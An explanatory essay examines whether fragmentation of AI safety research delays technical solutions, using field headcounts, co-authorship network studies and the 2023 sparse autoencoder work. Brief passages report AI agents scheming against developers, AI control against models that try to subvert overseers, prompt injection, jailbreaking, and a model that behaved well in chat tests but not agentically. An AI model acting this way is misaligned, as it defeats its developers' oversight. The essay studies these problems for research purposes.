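# Fragmentation of AI safety research: how it affects solving technical problems before more capable systems are deployed

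## What AI safety research is and what fragmentation means

AI safety research is work on understanding, measuring and preventing harm from AI systems, especially technical work on the most advanced ones. Companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes do this work with different aims, methods and budgets, and very different access to the most advanced models. Some researchers think this fragmentation holds the field back. Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describes a split that is "fragmenting what should be a unified effort toward human-compatible AI". Others see an advantage in separate groups trying different approaches. The disagreement matters because companies keep deploying more capable models, and a safety method is much less useful if it is ready only after the model it was needed for is in use.

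### Three unsolved problems

The first problem is how to check work that humans cannot easily judge. Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. RLHF is useful because people can usually judge an answer more easily than they can write one, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?*. That advantage shrinks when the answer is a long proof or a large body of code. Research on supervising systems whose abilities exceed the supervisor's is called scalable oversight. One proposal is debate, in which a second system (often a copy of the first) attacks an answer, the first system defends it, and a human decides which side won. Researchers can test such methods by "sandwiching": they pick a task at which the model beats the supervisor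 but not an expert, let the supervisor try to get good work out of the model, and have the expert mark the result.

Most of these methods break a hard question into easier ones, but some of the pieces may still be hard. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding whether a new AI agent is scheming, that is, covertly working against its developers. Part of the evidence might be an experiment on a different model that researchers built to misbehave. Human experts may disagree about how much that experiment reveals about the new agent, and a wrong judgment could invalidate the whole safety assessment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress on scalable oversight protocols in limited settings, but no documented case of a leading company using one in production.

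Another problem is finding out what a model has represented internally. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and uses them to produce its output. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on hidden states. One probe was for the model's internal representation of whether a mathematical problem is solvable, and the other was for what the model's output states about it. Both probes did far better than chance, and they identified different directions in the space of hidden states. A model's statements are therefore incomplete evidence of what it has encoded.

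A method called LatentQA trains a second model to answer plain-language questions about the first model's hidden states. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the second model may reconstruct the original text from the hidden states and work out a plausible explanation from that text. Its answers can then be good without accurately describing the first model's internals.

Another problem is making good behaviour hold in new situations. Training reinforces good behaviour on a limited set of examples, and developers hope it carries over to other cases, but it doesn't always. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers applied standard RLHF to a model with unwanted tendencies. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks, where a model takes actions instead of just answering.

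*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes one way to test for this, which is to hold back a benchmark that probes the same failure mechanism as the training data but differs in scenario, domain or format. For power-seeking, the researchers held back some of the text games in a benchmark. For hallucination they used a different dataset, and for prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads) they switched to an agentic setting. The choice of test matters because a fix that works on new games might still fail in a new format.

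### Who does the work

A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, has most of what a safety researcher would want. It has the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), knowledge of what went into the training, and enough computing power to repeat experiments at full scale. But its safety researchers lack independence, because the managers who pay for their work also set the release dates and decide what outsiders may read. Time is also short, because the launch of the next model draws attention away from findings about the current one.

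University researchers can publish unwelcome results, and doctoral students can spend years on questions unrelated to any product. But few departments can afford to train a large model, so academics mostly study models whose weights anyone can download, or query commercial models through interfaces that reveal little about their internal workings. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI don't sell chatbots and can change direction quickly, but they must keep winning grants and need a company's permission for anything beyond ordinary access to its models. Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, have public money and enough standing to negotiate tests of unreleased models. Their access still depends largely on companies' goodwill, however, and a new government can change their task.

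People and projects often cross these lines. Redwood Research has worked with both FAR.AI and the UK institute on AI control, which covers techniques for running a model safely even if it tries to subvert its overseers. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) published *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Kasirzadeh was affiliated with both Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind.

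In the 2000s and early 2010s, the field consisted of only a few nonprofits, notably the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, and a few academics, such as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. They mainly theorised about what a highly capable system might do if its goals conflicted with those of humans. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues, based at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit with helping to set the early technical agenda. The community around this work was close-knit. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who found that the group had roots in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and relied heavily on trust, reputation and shared jargon. Ahmed and colleagues saw a danger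 of monoculture in the group.

AI safety research grew with large language models, which gave researchers something to experiment on and led companies to build safety teams. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and the British and American governments announced their own safety institutes in 2023. Safety also became an ordinary subject at machine-learning conferences. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts over two thousand safety papers from 2020 to 2025, with a shift over time from understanding models towards attacking and constraining them. Much new work is not published at conferences, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to add preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers to build a fair sample.

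### Four forms of fragmentation

AI safety research is dispersed when many groups do it, and fragmented when those groups do not share plans, results, methods or access. The joint projects on AI control are dispersed but not very fragmented, at least among the partners.

When research is fragmented between organisations, two companies could each spend months on the same failure because neither sees the other's internal reports, or a nonprofit could start on a problem that a university group has already found to be a dead end.

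Intellectual communities can also become separated. The best-studied case is the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals more with present harms such as discrimination. Roytburg finds that over 80% of collaborations stay within one of the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how far papers from each field engage with the other, and they class 95.4% as "disengaged". Only 59 of more than 3,500 papers count as "critical bridging", their term for work that maps the disagreements and still looks for shared problems. They describe disengagement in terms of deliberate refusal, but they give their lowest engagement score to any paper that never mentions the other field, and a paper on a narrow technical question may have no reason to. They argue that separation leaves problems on the border between the fields unaddressed and leads one side to rediscover ideas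 the other already had. They also acknowledge that separate communities can pursue independent lines of inquiry, which a forced merger would dilute.

Groups can work on the same problem and still produce results that are hard to combine, because they use different methods and standards. In the sample behind *Whose Safety?*, 93.8% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, compared with 68.5% of ethics papers. Ethics researchers draw far more on participants, audits and deployed systems. This can also happen within safety research. If one team tests a fix on new scenarios and another tests a rival fix in a new format, both may report that their fix "generalises", but a reader cannot tell which is better.

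The last form of fragmentation is between researchers who have model access and those who don't. Access ranges from sending queries to inspecting weights and training. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for their own research. In those cases, an outsider with a customer account is studying a different model from the one the company's researchers use.

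These kinds of fragmentation are distinct, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. An outside team can have a very good relationship with a company, use the same methods, and belong to the same social circle, yet still have no access to the weights. The early field had little intellectual fragmentation, and Ahmed and colleagues' worry about monoculture is about that closeness.

### Where the field ends

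How fragmented the field looks also depends on how one defines it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three conceptions of AI safety. On what they call the Safety Conception, a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation as well as large-scale catastrophe, but not research on what makes power legitimate or on using AI for new forms of political representation. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic risks from future systems. The Engineering Conception includes work to the extent that it uses the methods of safety engineering, such as hazard identification and risk analysis.

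If a researcher on biased hiring software and a researcher on deceptive AI agents never read each other's work, that counts as fragmentation under the Safety Conception, which places them in the same field. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the first researcher belongs to a different field, so the lack of contact is no more surprising than it would be between a chemist and an economist. The Engineering Conception includes an engineer who builds anomaly detectors but excludes a philosopher who asks whether intelligent agents in general have reason to seek power, though both may worry about the same future system.

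Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the broad definition better explains why the field's central projects belong together, since work on interpretability or robustness is mostly about existing models and isn't tied to any one kind of harm. They say a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what is in its training text. They also argue that the broad definition would reduce harm more, because researchers would rank projects by how much harm they can be expected to prevent, regardless of whether they address present harms or which methods they use. They respond to the objection that catastrophic risks would then get less attention by saying that such work would keep its priority if the harm it could be expected to prevent justified it. They conclude that companies should not run separate ethics and safety teams.

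The argument about explanation seems strong to the extent that the shared causes are real. The argument about harm is weaker because it compares an imagined community that ranks every project on merit with communities that have a built-in restriction, so the imagined community does better almost by definition. A real community could adopt the broad definition and still fund projects because of personal ties. The argument also doesn't show that joining the two communities would produce any particular technical solution sooner. The gap between safety and ethics matters to the question of delay where one side has knowledge that the other needs.

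### Internal and external deployment

Deployment means putting a system to use. External deployment gives customers or the public access to it. Internal deployment, as Kwon and Casper define it, makes a system available only within the organisation that developed it. This goes beyond development because the organisation is already using the system for work.

Public and internal deployment can differ a great deal even when the underlying model is the same. Customers typically get a model with refusal training and content filters, through an interface that meters and logs their use. Employees may get fewer safeguards and a system with permission to read the company's code, run programs or launch training runs. Users, journalists and rivals notice when a public product goes wrong, but outsiders learn about problems with internal use only if the company chooses to disclose them.

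*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will first be used inside the companies that develop them. If so, the deadline for safety research comes before the public launch. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks revealed failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. This is the company's account of its own conduct. If it is accurate, it is some evidence against the idea that every solution must come before any deployment, since limited deployment exposed the problem. But the failures first appeared inside the company, where outside researchers normally cannot observe them.

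### The claim as a chain

The claim that fragmentation leaves safety problems unsolved when more capable systems arrive has three causal steps:

1. Dispersion causes lost work or missing knowledge.
2. The loss delays solutions.
3. Companies deploy systems before the solutions exist.

Each step can fail. Dispersed groups may publish, exchange staff and run joint projects, so that little is lost. Repeated work is duplication only if nobody gains from the repetition, and a second team that repeats an experiment and gets a different answer has gained something. A coverage gap, a problem that people judge important but that few or none of them work on, could just as well arise inside a single giant laboratory if nobody there knew how to begin.

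Wasting months on a side question causes little delay if progress depends on solving a different, harder problem. In scalable oversight, the hard problem may be whether people can judge the pieces of a fuzzy research question any better than the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* treats this as an open question. Better sharing between researchers might help with it, or might just lead them all to get stuck on the same problem.

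A late solution leads to unsafe deployment only if the company deploys without waiting for it. A company may also fail to use a solution that is within reach, in which case the problem isn't a lack of research or poor organisation of it. No production use of scalable oversight protocols has been documented. The methods may not be ready, companies may not have adopted them, or companies may have adopted them without telling anyone. Only the first would be a delay in research, and one would still have to show that fragmentation caused it.

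## How dispersed the field is

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers, so every figure for the size of the field is an estimate. The most detailed is in a forum post, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which gives about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) on technical safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same amount spread over several people. For 2022, the same author estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

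### Counting the staff

The author listed all the organisations they could find and made "an intuitive guess" at each one's staff from its team page, LinkedIn presence and published work, so the counts are rough. One reader noticed that Apart Research, a nonprofit, appeared twice, with 10 full-time-equivalent staff in one row and 40 in the other; the table now lists it once, with 30. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the table lists 30. The technical list includes only one group at a Chinese university. It also leaves out people who work on safety only some of the time, and a large company could have many of them.

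Growth is even harder to estimate than size. Going by the founding dates in the table, the groups that already existed in 2022 now total 386 FTEs, well above the 300 that the author estimated at the time. Part of the apparent doubling since 2022 may therefore come from finding groups that the earlier count missed. But many of the groups that existed in 2022 have presumably grown since, so 386 is probably too high for that year.

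The non-technical figure is less relevant here. It includes 50 FTEs at the European AI Office, a regulator; 20 at Pause AI, a campaign group; and 15 at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. These organisations may matter a great deal to AI safety, but most of their staff aren't looking for technical solutions.

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column reprinted by Mint, reports a newer count that covers only four frontier developers. Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is a little over 3% of the companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It considered a broad range of people, including fellows on temporary contracts, participants in bug bounties (schemes that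 pay outsiders to report flaws) and people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff".

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the numbers were too low, but none of them offered a better one. Anthropic argued that safety work runs through all its key teams, and that Glass.ai's count of 119 people there "materially understates" the real number. That's plausible, since an engineer who makes training more reliable may be doing safety work without having "safety" in their job title. The argument is also convenient for Anthropic, which won't publish its own figure. The 3% also doesn't measure how the companies divide their research effort, because it is a share of all employees, including salespeople, lawyers and recruiters.

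The 373 and the 600 shouldn't be added together, because both counts include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and some people would be counted twice. The definitions also differ. The field-growth author tried to count teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and counted 40 FTEs at Anthropic. Glass.ai included people who keep products secure or try to prevent chatbots from sending users into psychosis, and found about three times as many. Some of that gap may be growth between 2025 and March 2026, but there is no way to tell how much.

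### How evenly the staff are spread

A list of organisations can make a field look more dispersed than it is, because a one-person project gets a row just like a large institute does. Economists deal with this problem by using a concentration index, the sum of squared shares. If s is a group's share of all FTEs, then

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is 1 if everybody works for one organisation and 1/n if staff are split equally among n organisations. It is also the probability that two FTEs picked at random (with replacement) belong to the same organisation.

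The technical table in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 66 active groups with 604 FTEs. The largest is the UK AI Security Institute, with 50 FTEs (8.3% of the total). Anthropic has 40, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, has 31, and Google DeepMind and Apart Research have 30 each. The sum of all 66 squared shares (H) is about 0.032, which is the concentration of a field with 31 groups of equal size. Eleven groups employ half the staff, and 38 have five FTEs or fewer.

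By this measure the field is very dispersed, and much of the dispersion is recent. Thirty of the 66 groups started in 2023 or later, and those groups now have about 40% of the staff.

The result depends heavily on how one counts company staff. If we replace the table's 85 FTEs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with Glass.ai's 373 people at four companies, H rises to at least 0.056, equivalent to about 18 equal groups. The column gives a separate figure only for Anthropic, so this minimum assumes that the other 254 people are split evenly among the remaining three companies. The calculation mixes two definitions of safety work, so it isn't a good estimate, but it shows that the field could be much more concentrated than the table suggests.

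H also measures only dispersion, not fragmentation. The table has separate rows for MATS, which pairs trainees with mentors from other organisations, and Constellation, a Berkeley workplace shared by several groups. The two have 38 FTEs between them. Listing them separately makes the field look more dispersed, but their main effect is probably to bring researchers together.

### Who writes papers with whom

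Co-authorship is better evidence about fragmentation, because people who write a paper together have at least shared their results. The large co-authorship study is Roytburg's, on AI safety and ethics.

Roytburg started with 102,329 papers published at 12 conference venues between 2020 and 2025. A search for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords reduced these to 11,831, and a language model then removed papers whose main topic was something else, leaving 6,442. A paper that matches only safety keywords is labeled pure safety, one that matches only ethics keywords is pure ethics, and one that matches both is mixed. Authors are labeled the same way, based on all their papers. In the network, each author with at least two papers is a point, and a line joins any two who have written a paper together.

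The finding that over 80% of collaborations stay within one field is based on the share of links that join two authors from the same community (homophily), which was 83.1%. Roytburg interprets these as links between people who both work only on safety or both work only on ethics.

The published numbers don't fit that reading. Of the 4,564 authors, 51% are mixed, so one would expect many links to involve them. But Roytburg also reports that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' are with other ethics researchers. Those percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the two groups. The 491 within-group links are 83.1% of the 591 total, which leaves no room for links to mixed authors.

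It seems more likely that the calculation assigned mixed authors to whichever side they leaned towards than that it dropped them. The 83.1% would then be about people's leanings, which is a weaker claim than one about exclusive specialists. If mixed authors had been dropped, homophily should have been 100%, because under the labels as Roytburg describes them, pure authors from opposite sides can never be co-authors. Every paper in the sample contains at least one safety or ethics keyword, and its keywords count towards the labels of everyone who wrote it. If a pure safety author and a pure ethics author wrote a paper together, its keywords would make at least one of them mixed.

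Another problem with the labels is that writing a paper together makes two authors look alike. If each has only two papers and one is joint, much of each author's label comes from the same text, so they would tend to get the same label even if they had chosen each other at random. Roytburg compared the real network with versions in which the labels were shuffled among authors, and found significantly higher homophily in the real one. But shuffling also removes the resemblance that comes from shared papers, so this test can't separate that resemblance from a preference for one's own community. A better test would label each author in a pair using only the papers that the other did not help write.

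I expect a real divide would remain after that correction. If the two sides were similar in size and paired at random, about half of all links would stay within one side, and 83% is far above that. The study leaves the size of the divide uncertain.

### A few people in the middle

Roytburg also claims in the abstract that 5% of papers account for over 85% of the connections between the fields. The detailed results, however, are about authors, not papers. They give the proportion of shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers that run through the best-connected authors, and compare it with the proportion in two kinds of randomised network. One kind keeps the links and shuffles the labels, while the other rewires the links without changing how many each author has.

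| Authors | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The top 5% of authors carry 88.1% of the paths in the real network, and would carry 86.4% if the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random. Almost all of the concentration therefore comes from the co-authorship network as a whole, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else.

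Roytburg also describes the connection between the fields as unusually fragile, because removing the most connected authors weakens it faster than in the randomised networks. But in the table, removing 200 authors lowers the top 5%'s share by less in the real network (37 percentage points) than with shuffled labels (39) or rewired links (59).

The evidence on distance is mixed too. In 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, the two are within five co-authorship steps of each other (a co-author is one step away, a co-author's co-author two). Shuffling the safety and ethics labels would give 21.5%, so there is some separation. But only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs are that close, so an ethics researcher is less likely to be within five steps of another ethics researcher than of a safety researcher. Even among safety researchers, the figure is only 23.6%. This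 could reflect fragmentation within AI safety, or it could be normal for a young field in which many people have written only two or three papers. Telling which would require the same figure for a comparable field.

The sample limits these findings because it excludes preprints, company reports and forum posts. It would miss *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, for example. Many of the nonprofits in that table publish mostly outside conferences, so the sample may miss collaborations between them. It also misses colleagues who read each other's drafts every week but don't co-author papers.

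### Common subjects and separate literatures

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included preprints and asked instead whether the two fields work on the same problems. One of them read each paper's title and abstract and assigned it up to three categories of risk and of mitigation, from lists they had drawn up together for each field.

A comparison of AI ethics and AI safety papers found a good deal of overlap. Researchers in both fields worry about models that nobody can interpret, benchmarks that don't measure what they are supposed to, and systems that fail when the data change. Both try to get human values into AI systems. Both also use autoencoders, networks that compress data into a simpler representation, though ethics researchers use them to find bias and safety researchers use them to discover which concepts a model has learned. Even among papers that don't engage with the other field, 28% of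 the categories in safety papers come from the ethics list, and 17% of those in ethics papers come from the safety list.

60% of the safety papers and 75% of the ethics papers never refer to the other field. The few that engage with it closely tend to discuss values and governance. About 20% of the disengaged papers address robustness to attack, but none of the 59 critical bridging papers do.

A lack of contact between the fields could cause technical problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a warning by Weidinger and colleagues that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models can bias the models against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof by Ghazi and colleagues that making a learning system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. A team that knows only one of the two literatures could easily fix one problem while making the other worse. Both examples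 are good reasons for more contact between the fields, although neither is a case where a lack of contact delayed a solution.

I find the overlap in topics more convincing than the exact percentages. A paper's field depends on where it appeared, so a safety team's paper on jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) counts as ethics if the team presents it at an ethics conference. Some of the overlap may come from people in one community publishing at the other's venues, which would itself be a kind of contact. Nobody independently checked the topic categories.

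The researchers checked the language model's engagement and integration scores against their own on a subset of 272 papers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures are not an independent check. The 60% and 75% figures are probably less sensitive to this problem, because it is much easier to judge whether a paper mentions the other field at all than how deeply it engages.

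The two studies are compatible because people can work on similar problems while writing with different colleagues and citing different papers, which seems to be roughly what happens. Where the problems are the same, researchers could be duplicating each other's work, but neither study checked for this.

### New laboratories

The number of companies doing fundamental AI research is also growing quickly. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) reports that *The Economist* counted 29 "neolabs", startups that put long-term research ahead of immediate profit, all founded within a two-year span. Together they raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, and only slightly more than half had published any code.

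Other counts differ because the category is loosely defined. Radical Ventures' *the rise of the neolab* reports more than 40 over three years, with $40 billion raised, though Radical Ventures, as an investment firm, has an interest in making the trend look big. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* reports only that researchers and investors generally put the number "in the dozens".

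These 29 or 40 neolabs have different goals and shouldn't all be counted as new safety groups. Safe Superintelligence, the company of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, says that a safe superintelligence is its only goal and product. But Periodic Labs wants to automate scientific research, Humans& is building AI that helps people collaborate, and Flapping Airplanes is looking for new ways to train models. No one seems to have counted how many people at neolabs work on safety, and the field-growth table leaves out even Safe Superintelligence.

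Neolabs disperse AI development, which could affect safety research. A safety technique may or may not work with each new developer's architecture and training methods, and each developer has to decide whether to give outsiders access. Neolabs may also change who is available to do safety research, since Mint reports that they are luring promising students away from universities.

### What nobody has measured

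The data show that safety research is spread across dozens of organisations, most of them tiny. They also support a divide between safety and ethics, particularly in how rarely papers in one field mention the other, although the most quoted figure for that divide is shaky.

The evidence on fragmentation within AI safety itself is much thinner. Both large studies treat safety as a single block, so they can't show whether Anthropic's interpretability researchers know what Goodfire's are doing, or whether two nonprofits that test models for deception have compared their tests. A staff list can't show this either, and groups that look separate on it may share a donor, an agenda or an office. People who say that safety organisations keep plans and negative results from each other may well be right, but they are relying on individual cases and on how they would expect competing companies to behave.

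Unequal access to models is easier to establish, because outsiders know they don't have the weights. But there is no count of how many researchers have each kind of access, or of how many projects they have dropped or weakened for lack of it.

Researchers could fairly easily collect everything the 66 groups in the field-growth table published in a year, including preprints and forum posts, and record how often the groups wrote together, cited each other or reused each other's code. This would give a first measure of fragmentation among the people working on the technical problems. A survey could ask the same groups how often they had discovered too late that somebody else had already done the work.

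## Duplicated work and the value of parallel attempts

Repeated work is wasted only if nobody learns from it, so the harm from fragmentation depends on why groups repeat each other's work and what they gain by it.

### How groups come to repeat each other's work

Teams often duplicate work because they don't know each other's plans. A paper usually appears months after the work began, and another team can start the same project in the meantime with no way of finding out. Researchers also have a reason to keep their plans private, since a larger team could hear about a good idea and finish the work first.

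Advice about what isn't worth trying also spreads poorly. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, complained in a forum discussion that his colleagues kept testing their methods on tasks where interpretability had little chance of helping. He admitted that he had shared his own views on better tasks only in Google Docs comments and Slack messages.

Negative results often go unpublished. A team whose method fails has little to submit to a conference, so the next team may try the same thing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) remark that they found few negative results about sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding interpretable features inside models. Another participant in Marks's discussion recalled a 2023 comparison of simple ways to find concepts inside a model, which was published only as one figure in a longer paper. In hindsight,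 he thought it should have been a separate paper. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has tried to avoid this problem by posting short updates with replications and negative results that don't meet its bar for a paper.

Groups also rebuild existing tools because the originals are private, badly documented or made for a different model. This can take a lot of computing power as well as labour. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) estimated that a sparse autoencoder with 100 features for each of the 10,000 neurons in one layer of a model would have about 20 billion parameters and might cost more to train than the original model. If one of five groups releases its autoencoder, the other four can start work straight away instead of each training their own.

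### Diminishing returns to more researchers

Growth economists have a simple way to represent this kind of loss. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, revised a family of models whose predictions about the scale of research didn't fit the historical data. In his version, the output of L researchers is proportional to

L^λ, where λ is usually between 0 and 1

with everything else, including the existing stock of knowledge, held fixed. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If λ is lower, they produce less than that, partly because more of them are doing the same thing. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

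Doubling the number of researchers, L, multiplies output by 2^λ, which is 1.41 if λ is 0.5 and 1.68 if λ is 0.75. Output per researcher falls to 71% or 84% of its previous level. If the technical safety workforce doubled from 300 to 600 FTEs between 2022 and 2025, its yearly output might have grown by only 41% or 68%. These values of λ are examples, not estimates for AI safety.

Even a good estimate of λ wouldn't measure fragmentation. λ can be below 1 in a single laboratory with one director, because new recruits are less experienced or because everyone is competing for the same computing power.

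A badly fragmented field could also have a λ of 1. Suppose poor communication wastes a third of everyone's work, whatever the size of the field. Output is then proportional to two thirds of L, so doubling L still doubles output. λ describes only how output changes as a field grows, so it would not reflect this loss. Isolating the effect of fragmentation would require comparing fields of the same size that differ in how much their researchers share.

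### Independent attempts and copies

Now suppose that n teams try to solve a problem, and each has a probability p of succeeding. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the probability that they all fail. With five teams and p = 0.2, this comes to 0.67. But if all five use the same approach, and it works either for all of them or for none, the probability is still only 0.2. The other four teams have added nothing.

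Most real cases fall between independent attempts and copies, because teams that use different methods may still share an assumption. If the five attempts were equally likely to be independent or copies, the probability of success would be 0.44.

Even when attempts are independent, each additional team adds less than the one before. The second raises the chance of success by 16 percentage points and the fifth by only 8, since an earlier team may already have succeeded. There is a 26% chance that two or more of the five succeed. Measuring duplication by how many teams reached the same result would overstate the waste, because nobody knew at the start which team would succeed.

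This is another reason not to read λ as a measure of fragmentation. Five independent teams are 3.4 times as likely as one team to solve the problem, which is close to 5^0.75. If we measured output by the chance of a solution, this field would have a λ of about 0.75 even though no team had made an avoidable mistake. The teams could avoid overlapping successes by working one after another and stopping at the first success, but that could take up to five times as long. Merging them would improve the odds only if the merged team had more than a 67% chance of success, which is the chance that at least one of the five separate teams succeeds.

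Repeated work can be waste, replication or a true alternative. It's waste if the second team only establishes what people already knew. Replication means repeating a study to find out whether its result holds, which can be valuable even if every step is identical. A true alternative is an attempt that could succeed where the first one fails.

A repeated project can be waste or replication, depending on what people publish. If one team doesn't publish a failed experiment and another team unknowingly repeats it, the second failure could have confirmed the first, but nobody can compare them.

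### Sparse autoencoders in 2023

Interpretability researchers would like to read a model's concepts directly from its neurons, but a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In a small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

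A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo superposition. It takes a list of the first model's neuron activations, x, and approximates it as a sum of features:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and feature activity, so only a few features are active at a time. Researchers then try to work out what each feature represents from the text that activates it.

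Two groups published the sparse autoencoder method within weeks of each other. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, appeared in September 2023, and Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken and colleagues, on 4 October. Lee Sharkey and two colleagues had described the approach on a public forum in 2022. Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey's group with focusing on it while Anthropic was still exploring several options.

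In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a member of the other team writes that he believes both teams were "pleasantly surprised" to discover the overlap. The teams had some contact, though, as the acknowledgements of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* thank Adam Jermyn, a co-author of Anthropic's paper, for comments on an earlier draft.

The two projects also differed in useful ways. Huben's team studied the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, in two public models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Anthropic studied 512 neurons inside the layer of a one-layer model, training autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion data points. Both teams found interpretable features, which was evidence that the method didn't depend on one model or one part of a model. The comparison post calls the overlap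 "a form of replication".

Anthropic also invited outside researchers to comment, and its paper includes a summary of an independent replication by Neel Nanda. Nanda used a different one-layer model and found that the core results held. Oddly, more than half of his autoencoder's features were hardly ever active, and almost all of these detected the same thing. He released two trained autoencoders, a tutorial and some rough code, which saved later teams some of the work.

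Both of the original teams must have solved some of the same engineering problems, which probably wasted some effort. But the waste seems small compared with what researchers gained from seeing the method work in several settings, so dispersion probably helped in this case.

### Testing whether they are useful

The larger risk came afterwards, when many teams invested in sparse autoencoders. They improved different versions of the method, but most relied on the same assumption, that the features would be good enough to help with practical tasks. If that assumption was wrong, they could all fail together, as in the example of the five copies.

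In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this assumption by training probes to detect harmful requests. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples, some of which contained jailbreaks, and tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar examples. A probe that could use only one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features could fit it, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar examples. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

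The team decided to give lower priority to fundamental work on sparse autoencoders, and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. The method had still helped them notice accidental differences between their harmful and harmless examples, such as the punctuation at the end of a request, which a probe could have used to tell the examples apart without detecting harm.

Kantamneni and colleagues weakened even that positive result by finding similar problems in datasets without using sparse autoencoders. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe their results as "substantially more negative" than those in a post from a few months earlier. A team that had read only the earlier post could have started a project based on evidence that its authors no longer found convincing.

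Smith and colleagues say their own experiment wouldn't have been enough to make them change direction. They were also influenced by other teams' negative results, including Kantamneni's on probing, Farrell's on making models forget information and Wu's on steering model behaviour. Any one of these results could have been peculiar to its task, but together they were much harder to dismiss. In this case, the best evidence that parallel work can speed up a field is that these results helped a major team stop putting effort into a disappointing method.

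However, these tests weren't fully independent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda helped write both the DeepMind post and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and Kantamneni and Engels worked in Nanda's group at the MATS training programme. Nanda also did the 2023 replication of Anthropic's results. These connections help results spread between organisations, but teams that look separate may therefore share ideas about which experiments to run and how to interpret them.

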